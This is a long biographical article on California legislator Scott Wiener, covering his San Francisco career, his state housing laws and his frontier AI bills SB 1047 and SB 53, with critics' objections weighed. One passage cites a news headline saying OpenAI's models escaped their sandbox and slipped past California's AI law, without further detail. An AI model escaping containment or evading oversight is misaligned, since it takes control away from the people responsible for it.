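# Scott Wiener: from San Francisco supervisor to author of California's frontier AI law

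## City lawyer and San Francisco supervisor, 1997–2016

Scott Wiener (born 1970) is a Democrat who has represented San Francisco in the California State Senate since December 2016. In November 2026 he won the congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, gives up in January 2027. Pelosi had endorsed his opponent, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Chan conceded the day after the election (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Outside California, Wiener is known mostly for his work on housing and AI safety. He is a leading legislator in the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for cities, especially expensive ones, to allow more homes. AI safety here means work to prevent severe harm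 from advanced AI, such as help with weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of human control. Wiener wrote SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, a 2025 law on disclosure by developers of frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time and are trained with very large amounts of computing power.

A California legislator introduces a bill in either the 40-member Senate or the 80-member Assembly. Senate bills get the prefix SB and a number, and numbering restarts with each two-year session. Committees hear the bill first, and many bills fail there. If they approve it, the full house votes, and the other house then repeats the process. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote again to accept the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes it. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote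 in each house, but it almost never does. San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, has eleven members in a single chamber and serves as both city council and county board.

### Lawyer for the city

Wiener grew up in southern New Jersey and went to Duke University, where he helped form a Democratic club that campaigned against Senator Jesse Helms. He spent a year in Santiago, Chile, doing historical research on a Fulbright scholarship. After Harvard Law School he clerked for Justice Alan B. Handler of the New Jersey Supreme Court, then moved to San Francisco in 1997 to work as a litigator at Heller Ehrman White & McAuliffe. His official biography from his years as a supervisor, *Scott Wiener*, describes a practice in complex commercial litigation, with unpaid work for asylum seekers and low-income tenants facing eviction.

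In 2002 he became a deputy city attorney under Dennis Herrera, the elected head of San Francisco's legal department. He tried cases before juries, took appeals as far as the US Supreme Court and eventually supervised a group of lawyers on the trial team. In an early 2013 profile, the San Francisco Bay Guardian, a progressive weekly, described the job as mostly defending the police department.

One case illustrates the work. On 17 February 2003 Rodel Rodis, a lawyer and locally elected official, offered a drugstore cashier a 1985-series $100 bill that lacked the security features of newer notes. The manager suspected a counterfeit and called the police. The officers were unsure, so they arrested Rodis, handcuffed him and drove him to the station, where a Secret Service agent told them by telephone that the bill was genuine. The incident lasted about an hour. Rodis sued for false arrest. A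 federal district court and then, in 2007, a divided appeals panel refused the officers qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time.

Wiener was counsel of record, the lawyer answerable to the court, when the city asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Herrera, Hoeper and colleagues (2008), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, argued that earlier decisions had treated passing a suspect bill as sufficient grounds for arrest, so the officers could not have known that they needed separate evidence of intent to defraud. Citing the dozens of lawsuits a year against San Francisco and its officers that raised qualified immunity, they also argued that judges should be allowed, but no longer required, to rule on the constitutional question before turning to immunity. In January 2009 the Supreme Court adopted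 much the same position in another case, *Pearson v. Callahan*, and sent the Rodis case back. Nelson (2009), the judge who had written the 2007 opinion, then reversed course in *Rodis v. San Francisco*, calling the arrest unfortunate but granting the officers immunity without deciding whether police need evidence of intent before such an arrest.

Deputy city attorneys do not choose their clients, so the case is weak evidence of Wiener's own views on policing. His volunteer work is better evidence. He co-founded a neighborhood patrol in the Castro, the center of gay life in San Francisco. After winning office, he told the San Francisco Bay Guardian that he came, in some ways, "from a public-safety background."

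Wiener was still a deputy city attorney when he was elected to the Board of Supervisors in November 2010. *Supervisor Election Status* (2010), a note to clients from the land-use law firm Reuben, Junius & Rose, listed him in that job more than a week after the vote. His term on the Board began on 8 January 2011. He practiced law for fifteen years, nearly a decade of that for the city, according to the California State Senate's *Senator Wiener's Condensed Bio*.

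While practicing law, Wiener chaired the San Francisco Democratic Party from 2006 to 2008. The party's governing body is the elected Democratic County Central Committee. Wiener, a moderate by local standards, lost the chair in 2008 to Aaron Peskin, a leader of the city's progressives. Democrats hold almost every office in San Francisco, so the main political contest is between moderates and progressives.

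### How Wiener legislated

Wiener ran for the Board in District 8, which includes the Castro, Noe Valley and Glen Park. Harvey Milk, one of the first openly gay elected officials in the United States, once represented the district. San Francisco uses ranked-choice voting, in which ballots for eliminated candidates transfer to each voter's next choice. On 2 November 2010, Wiener won 42.4% of first choices and, after transfers, beat the progressive attorney Rafael Mandelman with 18,239 votes, or 55.4%. He won re-election in November 2014 with a first-round majority and left for the State Senate on 5 December 2016, partway through that term.

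The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' farewell tribute, *Commending Supervisor Scott Wiener* (2016), credited him with 102 ordinances and 209 resolutions. The tribute, which passed 11–0 with Wiener voting in favor, is hardly a neutral source, but the numbers are plausible. Peskin told the San Francisco Bay Guardian that he had written 205 ordinances in eight years as a supervisor, a faster rate than Wiener's. By the newspaper's count, David Chiu also introduced more legislation than Wiener during Wiener's first two years. The newspaper judged that Wiener stood out for how often he took on fights that others avoided.

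The public nudity ban was the most famous of these. Nudists had become a regular presence in the Castro, and in 2012 Wiener proposed banning public nudity except at events with a city permit. The Board passed the ban in November by six votes to five. Tom Temprano, president of the Harvey Milk Club, a progressive LGBT Democratic group, called Wiener's handling of public space "a huge bone of contention," citing both the ban and the removal of public benches from the Castro. Other critics complained that Wiener had held no town hall meeting. He answered that he had discussed the measure with constituents on both sides in hundreds of messages and conversations before introducing it. That is a fair reply to the charge that he consulted nobody, but in private exchanges opponents cannot hear and answer one another.

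On public transport, Wiener had different allies and opponents. In 2012 he tried to make nonprofit organizations pay a fee that the city charges developers to offset their projects' burden on transit. Affordable-housing groups joined the business lobby to defeat the proposal. Peter Cohen of the Council of Community Housing Organizations said that it "was sprung on us," and Ed Reiskin, the head of the transit agency, admitted that the agency had mishandled it. Wiener knew he lacked the votes, but he and the director of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition chose to force a vote so that supervisors would have to take a public position. He concluded from the defeat that transit advocates were badly organized.

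Two years later Wiener put forward Proposition B, a city charter amendment that tied the city's funding of Muni, its bus and rail system, to population growth. Three quarters of the new money was for making the service more reliable and the rest was for street safety. Voters approved the measure on 4 November 2014. Temprano had already pressed Wiener to show more concern for low-income riders, and had faulted him for opposing free Muni travel for young people. Wiener had argued that a more efficient system mattered more. Proposition B similarly put better service for everyone ahead of lower fares for some riders.

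His housing measures were small changes to rules. In 2014 he introduced one measure to allow new in-law units (small separate homes inside or beside an existing building) in the Castro, and another to allow them anywhere in the city in buildings undergoing earthquake strengthening. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Former Supervisor Scott Wiener* justifies in-law units as the cheapest kind of housing that needs no subsidy. He also wrote a law setting a clear deadline for appeals against projects under the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires environmental review of new development.

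Critics objected more to the direction of Wiener's policies than to any single unit. Tom Radulovich, who ran Livable City and agreed with Wiener on many issues, told the San Francisco Bay Guardian in 2013 that Wiener was "taking the brakes off of change," good and bad alike. Tenant advocates were harsher. Wiener was then co-sponsoring a plan to let about 2,500 jointly owned homes skip the lottery that capped condominium conversions at 200 a year. He wanted to help owners who could not refinance their mortgages. Ted Gullicksen of the San Francisco Tenants Union replied that a one-time amnesty would lead landlords to expect another, and so encourage evictions. Wiener's case for helping existing owners did little to address that fear for tenants whose apartments might be converted next.

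Peskin said that Wiener predictably sided with money and power, but the record from 2016 fits that description poorly. That year Wiener wrote the first law in the country to require fully paid parental leave. San Francisco employers must give new mothers and fathers up to six weeks, so the cost falls on business. John Avalos, a progressive who had served with Wiener on the land-use committee, told KQED that the city was "in a better place" for Wiener's work (*Scott Wiener Trades S.F. City Hall for State Capitol*, 2016).

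### Sugary drinks and compelled speech

Wiener's longest fight with an industry in these years was over soda. In 2014 he and five other supervisors put Measure E on the ballot, a tax of two cents an ounce on the distribution of sodas and other sweetened drinks. The sponsors wanted to reduce consumption and with it type 2 diabetes, and they reserved the revenue for nutrition, physical activity and health programs. Most of the local political establishment and many health organizations endorsed the tax. The American Beverage Association, the industry's trade group, spent more than $9 million against it. In November 55.6% of voters supported the measure, but it needed two thirds to pass.

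Wiener also wrote the country's first ordinance requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugar-sweetened drinks. The Board passed it, but the city eventually repealed it because, as Wiener later put it, "it was losing in court."

The legal difficulty was compelled speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies have some of this protection. Courts do allow the government to require certain statements in commerce, under a test from *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court case of the 1980s. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, explained while interviewing Wiener on the *Scaling Laws* podcast that under this test the statement must relate to a government interest and must be factual and uncontroversial (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). A drinks company can dispute that a health warning is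 factual and uncontroversial by challenging the science or by arguing that the wording singles out one product for a disease with many causes.

Wiener first called *Zauderer* a terrible decision. When Rozenshtein pointed out that the case had been meant to give governments more room, Wiener withdrew that and blamed the doctrine courts have since built on it. He said corporations should have some First Amendment protection, but the Supreme Court has taken it too far. The Chamber of Commerce had raised the same objection to his state law on carbon emissions disclosure, by his account without success. If making a company disclose information about safety or climate violates the First Amendment, he argued, then so might requiring listed companies to submit financial filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a result he called ridiculous.

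The comparison with financial filings is a good answer to anyone who thinks all compelled disclosure is suspect, but it is a weaker defense of the warning label. A company that files accounts reports facts about itself, whereas a warning puts the government's message about a product into an advertisement the company has paid for. Rules that make AI developers disclose their safety practices, such as those in SB 53, look more like financial filings. Rozenshtein expected the objection to be raised against SB 53 and suggested a similar defense, that developers mostly have to report what they have already done or admit that they have not done it. A company could still dispute whether such disclosures are "factual." Tons of carbon can be counted, but a developer's assessment of a catastrophe that has never happened is partly a matter of judgment, and the company could argue that the state has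 no right to make it publish one.

By the time Wiener left City Hall in December 2016, opponents were calling him "mean-spirited" for his stand against homeless people's tent encampments. He told KQED that he regretted not doing enough on housing. He believed the state could no longer leave housing to individual cities and would have to take a larger role.

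## The State Senate: housing, the budget and technology law

Wiener ran for the State Senate in 2016, when San Francisco's senator, Mark Leno, reached his term limit. Leno endorsed Wiener over Jane Kim, a progressive who served with Wiener on the Board of Supervisors. Kim led the primary by 669 votes. California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party, so the two Democrats met again in November, and Wiener won by 51.0% to 49.0%, a margin of about 8,100 votes. He won re-election by wider margins, with 57.1% of the vote against another Democrat, Jackie Fielder, in 2020 and 77.8% against a Republican, Yvette Corkrean, in 2024.

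### Faster approvals under SB 35

California sets a housing target for each region, which the region divides among its cities and counties. SB 35, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in September 2017, takes away a city's discretion over certain apartment projects if the city falls behind on its share.

*Streamlining Multifamily Housing Production in California*, by Manji and Finnigan (2023) of the Terner Center, a housing research institute at UC Berkeley, describes the process. Officials may check a proposal only against objective zoning and design standards, and the project skips review under the California Environmental Quality Act. The city has 60 days to decide whether a project qualifies and 90 days to finish any design review. For projects with more than 150 homes, the limits are 90 and 180 days. In return, builders of more than ten homes must pay prevailing wages, and they cannot demolish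 housing that tenants have rented in the last ten years.

Builders must also make 10% of the homes affordable if the city has missed its target for permitting market-rate housing, and 50% if it has missed its target for poorer households, according to California YIMBY's *SB 423 Extension Fact Sheet* (2023). "Affordable" here means within reach of households earning 80% of the area's median income.

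The Terner Center counted 156 projects, totaling 18,215 homes, that used the law between 2018 and 2021. Nearly two thirds of the projects were entirely affordable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A California housing law led to thousands of new homes, report says* (2023). The count includes projects still awaiting approval, and approved projects can stall for lack of money, so the number of homes built could be much lower.

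The number of homes that exist because of SB 35 is even harder to establish. Cities might have approved many of these projects anyway, only more slowly, and some had their own fast-track programs. Manji and Finnigan drew on cities' annual reports and interviews with 29 planners, developers, lawyers and state officials. They found that developers mostly used SB 35 where local officials already supported it and could cite the state law when residents objected. Where officials were hostile, developers often avoided using the law to protect their relationship with those officials and their access to local funds.

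There are exceptions. In Sebastopol, a developer of farmworker housing started with the city's ordinary process in 2019 and switched to SB 35 in 2022. Burbank refused a townhouse project, then approved a modified version after a lawsuit and a state notice of violation. Projects could save time even in willing cities. One interviewee said that faster approval let a project apply for an earlier round of public funding, saving two years. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reforms Spur Faster Housing Approvals in California* (2024) describes one city where nine projects took a median of about four months. The only similar project there from 2014 to 2017 had taken more than a year, though one project is a weak basis for comparison. San Francisco still took more than three years on average to approve new housing, the slowest in the state, according to a 2023 state audit that Pew cites.

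Wiener told the Los Angeles Times that every such law "starts out slow." His SB 423, enacted in 2023, extended SB 35 by ten years, loosened a requirement that had usually meant hiring union workers, and applied the law to coastal areas that the original had exempted.

### Housing near transit: SB 827 and SB 50

SB 35 speeds up approval of buildings that local zoning already permits. Wiener's more ambitious project was upzoning, or changing land-use rules to permit taller or denser housing. In January 2018 he introduced SB 827, which would have made cities allow buildings of four to eight stories within half a mile of a major transit stop or a quarter of a mile of a stop on a frequent bus route. The bill would also have removed parking requirements and limits on the number of homes per site (San Francisco Planning Department, 2018). Wiener wanted to ease the housing shortage and cut carbon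 emissions by letting more people live where they could manage without a car.

Local governments, construction unions and organizations representing low-income residents and communities of color opposed Wiener. Times of San Diego's *Opponents of Senate Bill 827* noted that any one of these groups would have been difficult to take on in Sacramento.

Local governments objected to losing control over planning, and San Francisco also had a financial objection. Permission to build higher makes land more valuable, and the city often bargained for some of that gain in affordable housing, transit or parks. SB 827 would have given landowners the extra height without such bargaining. Kim, then running for mayor, called it "a giveaway without asking anything in return," the Potrero View reported. She also co-sponsored the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution opposing California Senate Bill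 827* (2018), which passed on 3 April. The financial objection is stronger than a general appeal to local control because it applies even if the city should have more housing.

Tenant advocates feared that owners would tear down older apartment buildings to put up larger ones, and that new, expensive apartments would push up rents nearby. They said Wiener had blindsided them. He added protections against displacement in March and April and reduced the maximum height to four or five stories, but the advocates found the protections inadequate. Planetizen (2018) reported that neither Wiener nor Brian Hanlon, the head of California YIMBY, seemed to have foreseen the advocates' opposition.

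The bill died at its first hearing, on 17 April 2018. It needed seven votes on the 13-member Senate Transportation and Housing Committee and got four, with six against and three members not voting (Dawid, *Four Interest Groups Contributed to the California Transit-Housing Bill's Defeat*, 2018). Wiener and his co-author, Nancy Skinner, were the only Democrats in favor. The other two yes votes came from inland Republicans (Legal Planet, *SB 827 (To Boost Homes Near Transit) Killed In Committee*, 2018).

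Wiener tried again with SB 50, which would have allowed four- and five-story buildings near train stations, along major bus lines and in areas with many jobs. It would also have allowed duplexes and fourplexes where cities permitted only single-family houses. This time the construction unions' state council supported him, but Senate leaders shelved the bill in 2019. Cesar Diaz, the council's legislative director, protested to them that any serious housing plan needed measures this strong, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How California's big plans to address housing affordability crashed* (2019).

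Before SB 50 came back in January 2020, Wiener gave cities more time and the option of writing their own plans for the same amount of housing. Reason's *For the Third Year in a Row, California Legislators Have Killed* reported that the changes won over a number of local governments, including Silicon Valley suburbs, but no senators from the Los Angeles area. The bill got 18 votes to 15 in the Senate, three short of the 21 it needed, with six senators abstaining, according to JURIST's *California Senate rejects bill intended to ease statewide housing woes* (2020). CityLab (2020) counted eight Los Angeles-area Democrats among the opponents. KQED quoted Los Angeles senator Holly Mitchell, who objected by asking, "Who has the privilege of living where?"

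Much of the dispute was about how new market-rate apartments affect rents. Wiener's supporters held that scarcity makes housing expensive, so more homes of any kind would help. Opponents replied that developers would build for wealthier newcomers and leave poorer renters worse off. Both can happen at once, since construction can hold down rents across a region while redevelopment forces out the tenants of a particular building. SB 50 was meant to limit this displacement by restricting demolition of tenants' homes and requiring developments of more than ten homes to contribute to below-market housing. The coalition of low-income advocates still thought the contribution was too small compared with what landowners would gain.

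### Smaller bills, then SB 79

Wiener turned to smaller buildings in 2020 with SB 902, which would have allowed two to four homes on single-family lots, depending on the size of the city. SB 1120, which he co-authored the same year, would have required cities to approve duplexes. Both failed, but in 2021 Newsom signed three related bills. SB 9, which Wiener co-authored, allowed up to four homes on most single-family lots, though the Los Angeles Times reported two years later that few owners were using it. SB 10 made it easier for cities to permit denser housing near transit, and SB 478 stopped cities from using minimum lot sizes and limits on floor area to make small apartment buildings impossible. In 2022 Wiener backed AB 2097, an Assembly bill that abolished parking requirements near transit, a change that had been part of SB 827 when it died four years earlier.

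He returned to the idea of allowing denser housing near transit in 2025 with SB 79. Regardless of local zoning, the law permits buildings of up to nine stories next to the busiest transit stops and about four stories toward the edge of a half-mile radius. Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it would "erode local control" and fall hardest on neighborhoods with few resources. Homeowners' groups, tenant advocates and historic preservationists also campaigned against it.

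Wiener made major concessions to pass the bill. KPBS's *Gavin Newsom signs law overhauling local zoning to build more housing* (2025) reports 13 rounds of amendments. The bill was originally meant for the whole state, but the amendments limited it to eight urban counties and to stops served by trains, light rail or frequent buses with their own lanes. Cities may adopt alternative plans. Developers must set aside some homes at below-market rents, which partly answers the complaint about giveaways. The law takes effect later in certain lower-income neighborhoods.

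SB 79 passed its final votes 21–8 in the Senate and 43–19 in the Assembly, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Newsom signs sweeping transit housing bill*. It needed 21 votes in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, so losing one Senate vote would have stopped it. Newsom signed the bill on 10 October 2025.

Wiener had made many concessions for SB 50 too, so concessions alone do not explain the result. The Legislature had also changed. *Scott Wiener passed laws that made it easier to build in California*, a March 2026 review of his record by the news site CalMatters, carried by Piedmont Exedra, found that legislative majorities now accepted, at least in their rhetoric, that the state should promote housing over local objections. It credited Wiener with more of that shift than any other legislator.

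SB 79 took effect on 1 July 2026, while cities were still mapping where it would apply, according to Gotta's report from San Diego, *Here's where the state's new housing law will (and won't) apply* (2026). By late August, a nonprofit backed by the California Association of Realtors had sued three cities. According to *Three California cities sued over transit housing law defiance* (Once, 2026), the nonprofit accuses San Diego of excluding land near trolley stations because of gaps in the city's own sidewalks, and San Francisco, Wiener's own city, of wrongly exempting land as "industrial employment hubs." The third city, Montebello, had imposed a moratorium on SB 79 projects. San Francisco said it would respond in court. If judges accept these exemptions, the law will cover considerably less land than its half-mile radius suggests.

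California builders started about 100,000 homes in 2025, roughly as many as in 2019, when Newsom took office, according to a CalMatters commentary (2025). Abridged's *Almost nowhere in California is building enough, according to the state* reported that in 2026 fewer than a third of cities and counties were on track to permit enough market-rate housing. These figures are evidence that Wiener's laws had not yet ended the shortage, but they are a poor test of SB 79, which was too new to have produced many buildings. High interest rates and a shortage of workers were also holding construction back. In PBS's *Almost nowhere in California is building enough housing*, a state housing department spokesperson said developers had already used SB 79 and a recent exemption from environmental review to advance projects with thousands of proposed homes.

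### The budget chair

That exemption had passed as part of the state budget, which Wiener helped oversee. He became chair of the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee in 2024, and Ballotpedia's page *Scott Wiener* lists him in the post for the 2025–26 session. The governor proposes a budget in January and revises it in May, and the Legislature must pass one by 15 June. The committee examines the proposal department by department and prepares the Senate's version. Its chair runs the hearings and helps the Senate's leader negotiate with the Assembly and the governor.

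The committee also handles "trailer bills," which make the legal changes a budget needs. Lawmakers can use them to pass major policy quickly, without the usual committee hearings. In 2025 they used this process to pass the exemption of most urban apartment projects from review under the California Environmental Quality Act. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *2025 California Housing Legislative Update* (2026) called the maneuver rare and credited Newsom with securing it. Wiener had wanted such changes for years. In 2024 he proposed exempting most projects in downtown San Francisco for a decade. The head of the environmental group Save the Bay called that idea "pretty extreme."

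The 2024 budget included $80 million for security grants to institutions at risk of attack, a priority of the Legislative Jewish Caucus, which Wiener co-chaired. The caucus had won nearly as much for its priorities in 2021, before he led the committee, so his new position was probably not decisive.

### Technology, disclosure and a defeat in court

Wiener's best-known technology law before the AI bills was SB 822, on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The Federal Communications Commission had adopted net neutrality rules under President Obama and repealed them under President Trump. SB 822 restored them within California in 2018. It also banned zero-rating, in which a provider exempts favored services from a customer's data limit.

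The US Justice Department and several trade groups sued, arguing that federal law displaced the state's rules. The department withdrew in 2021 under President Biden, and a federal judge refused to block the law. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2022, reasoning that the commission had given up its own authority to impose such rules and so could not forbid states to impose them. Wiener later made a similar argument about AI, that California may regulate it where the federal government has not.

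His carbon-disclosure law, SB 253 of 2023, is closer to the AI bills in its method. It requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in California to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, including those of their suppliers and customers. The law relies on investors, customers and regulators to use the information, rather than requiring companies to emit less. SB 53 would later rely on disclosure by AI developers in much the same way. Some of the emissions figures are estimates, because companies often cannot measure their suppliers' emissions directly.

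Courts rejected SB 27, a 2019 law Wiener co-authored, because it made releasing tax returns a condition of running for federal office. The law required presidential candidates to release their returns before they could appear on California's primary ballot. The obvious target was Donald Trump, who had not released his. A federal judge blocked the law that September, finding that it violated several provisions of the US Constitution and a federal statute. In November the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it also violated the state constitution, which protects nationally recognized candidates' place on the primary ballot.

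### Effectiveness and campaign money

The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a project of the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University, ranked Wiener the most effective member of the State Senate in 2023–2024. He had been in the top five in every earlier session he served. The score reflects how many bills a legislator writes, how far they advance and how substantial they are, according to Piedmont Exedra. It is good evidence of skill at passing laws, but it does not measure whether the laws do any good. A law can raise its author's score even if courts later strike it down or builders ignore it.

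Opponents of Wiener's housing bills have called him a shill for developers. He raised about $1.1 million for his 2020 campaign, 83% of it from donors who gave $1,000 or more. Real estate interests gave 30.6% of the total, the largest share, while tech gave 15.4% and labor unions 11.3%. That year he was trying to pass SB 50, a bill many property owners stood to profit from. But he had been working to allow more housing since he was a supervisor, and donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. The tech money is harder to see as payment for favors, since four years later Wiener proposed safety rules that much of the industry fought.

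## How Wiener took up AI safety, and the two frontier AI bills

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues in 2025 that he became interested in AI safety when AI lab employees and startup founders he trusted asked him to talk about it. He went to a series of dinners and salons, where guests worried that everyone was relying on the labs' voluntary safety promises and wanted to explore legislation.

Other accounts support parts of this. The New York Times reported that Wiener attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023 with young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers. Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047, quotes that report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and adds that someone asked Alexander's former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch on the drive to the senator's office, and heard months later that he had taken it to heart. Safety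 advocates were evidently seeking Wiener out. But Wiener is the only source for the claim that lab employees and founders approached him first, and he did not name them.

Alexander credits much of the bill's detail to its three co-sponsors. In California an outside organization can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and campaigning for it. The co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that came up with CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Alexander's sources were anonymous members of the campaign, who may have overstated its role. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office, lists the same groups or their affiliates as sponsors but does not specify how much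 of the text each wrote.

### SB 1047: from outline to veto

Wiener says he began work in early 2023. That September he published an intent bill, an outline meant to draw comments before he wrote the full text. He recalls texting the link to venture capitalists and tech executives, including some he expected to dislike it, and getting almost no response. Before introducing SB 1047, he also sent a draft to several people who, he says, either raised no objection or called it reasonable, but later opposed it. He declined to name them, so outsiders cannot check his account.

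In February 2024, the month he introduced the bill, Wiener described a livelier process to the news site Semafor. He said he had spent nearly a year meeting people with all sorts of views and had already made changes in response, some suggested by people who favor faster AI development. Both descriptions could be true if the comments came in meetings and not in reply to the outline. The interview also supports his memory of a calm start. He had expected people to yell at him, but more of them seemed angry about his bill to cap the speed of new cars.

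SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause "critical harm," take precautions against it, and be able to shut the models down. Critical harm included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks causing more than $500 million in damage, and other harms on that scale. An outside firm would have audited developers every year, and the attorney general would have enforced the law. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and set up CalCompute.

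The calm lasted about three months, until several popular X accounts that favor rapid AI development attacked the bill. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Pelosi opposed it too.

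Wiener mainly argued that the bill only asked the big labs to do what they had publicly promised, and he found it odd that they objected. The labs did have a reason to object, because a company can reinterpret or drop a promise but has to answer in court for breaking a law. That is also a good reason to want the law. By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels, according to a Future of Life Institute assessment cited in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

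Critics also wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves. In Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), Wiener answered that the state should do both, and that developers should make their models less likely to help someone shut down the power grid if they reasonably can. He added that many of the same critics were also fighting bills that regulated uses. Critics warned that AI companies would leave California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based, and that opponents of the state's 2018 data privacy law had wrongly predicted a similar exodus.

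The objection that most changed the bill concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot switch off copies running on other people's computers, so critics feared that the shutdown rule would end open release altogether. Wiener amended the bill to limit the duty to models still in the developer's possession. Another amendment made anyone who substantially retrained an open model responsible for the result. These changes removed an impossible demand, but they also meant that nobody would have to be able to stop a dangerous model once it had spread, which left testing before release as the remaining protection.

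Anthropic asked for further changes, including removing a new state office that would have received developers' reports. Wiener said he was open to that, and Alexander reports that the company came around to the bill after he took its feedback into account.

Some opponents charged that Wiener had drafted the bill in secret and listened to only one side. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who disagrees with Wiener on much of AI policy, raised this with him in 2025. Wiener called it conspiracy thinking and pointed to the published outline, the texts to investors and the open-source amendments. The outline is convincing evidence against secrecy, since anyone could read it months before the bill existed. It is weaker evidence against one-sidedness, because all three co-sponsors wanted regulation, and critics invited to comment on a draft have less influence than the people who help write it. Once the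 critics organized, though, they won substantial changes.

Wiener also says the public was on his side, citing polls that showed nearly 80% support, with tech workers more supportive than the general public. He mentions one poll that supporters and opponents designed together. Alexander reports that a joint poll found 62% in favor and 25% against. Excluding undecided respondents, support was 71%, a clear majority but below Wiener's figure. Frazier objected that asking people about AI risk is like asking whether quasars will end the world, because nobody knows but it sounds scary. Agreeing on fair wording does not solve that problem. The poll is decent evidence that Californians liked the idea of safety rules for powerful AI, but it provides little evidence of whether they would have chosen this bill's thresholds and penalties.

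The Assembly passed SB 1047 49–15, and the Senate approved the final version 29–9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also warned against holding back innovation.

In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these points while there was time to amend it. Newsom objected that small models can be dangerous too, but Alexander noted that opponents had mostly feared the rules would reach small developers. Newsom may be right about small models, but that is a reason to add rules for them, and the veto left large models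 without any. Alexander also considered the more generous reading that Newsom wanted to regulate the businesses that apply AI and not the labs that build it. That approach would do little about terrorists, who would ignore the rules. Alexander's own explanation is lobbying by rich investors close to Newsom, which is plausible but mostly inference.

### SB 53: from liability to disclosure

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a group of experts to recommend rules for frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. Wiener said two of the three had opposed the bill. Li had been among its most vocal critics, and Alexander pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her AI company.

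Wiener started again with the two least controversial parts of the old bill, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Capitol Weekly's *Senator Scott Wiener* (2025) records that SB 53 still contained only these on 8 July 2025, when he told a Sacramento conference that he planned to add transparency rules from the experts' report. In that report, published on 17 June, the group endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. It also found growing evidence that AI could help novices make weapons and that developers could lose control of it. Because the group's leaders included opponents of SB 1047, these findings made it harder to dismiss the new bill as the work of one faction.

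Wiener made further concessions before the final votes. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that late amendments dropped the audit requirement and narrowed the bill to the biggest companies. The Legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and stopped requiring companies to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm. OpenAI lobbied against the bill anyway. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, and it became chapter 138 of that year's statutes, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

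Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. Under SB 1047, a developer that skipped safety testing could have faced legal claims if something then went wrong. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, but creates no new liability for harm done by AI. This approach avoids much of the fight over SB 1047 but invites the objection that the state is compelling speech.

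Wiener went further on the *Scaling Laws* podcast, agreeing with his hosts that a company without a safety policy could say so and take the public criticism. The statute is stricter for large companies. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a safety framework, though it largely decides which precautions to include. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The developer may redact trade secrets, but it may not make misleading statements about its compliance.

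Developers below the revenue threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model, but not the longer framework. Wiener was not quite right when he said they must disclose a summary of their safety policy.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Ordinary employment law, as Wiener explains it, protects whistleblowers who report illegal acts. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers that break no law.

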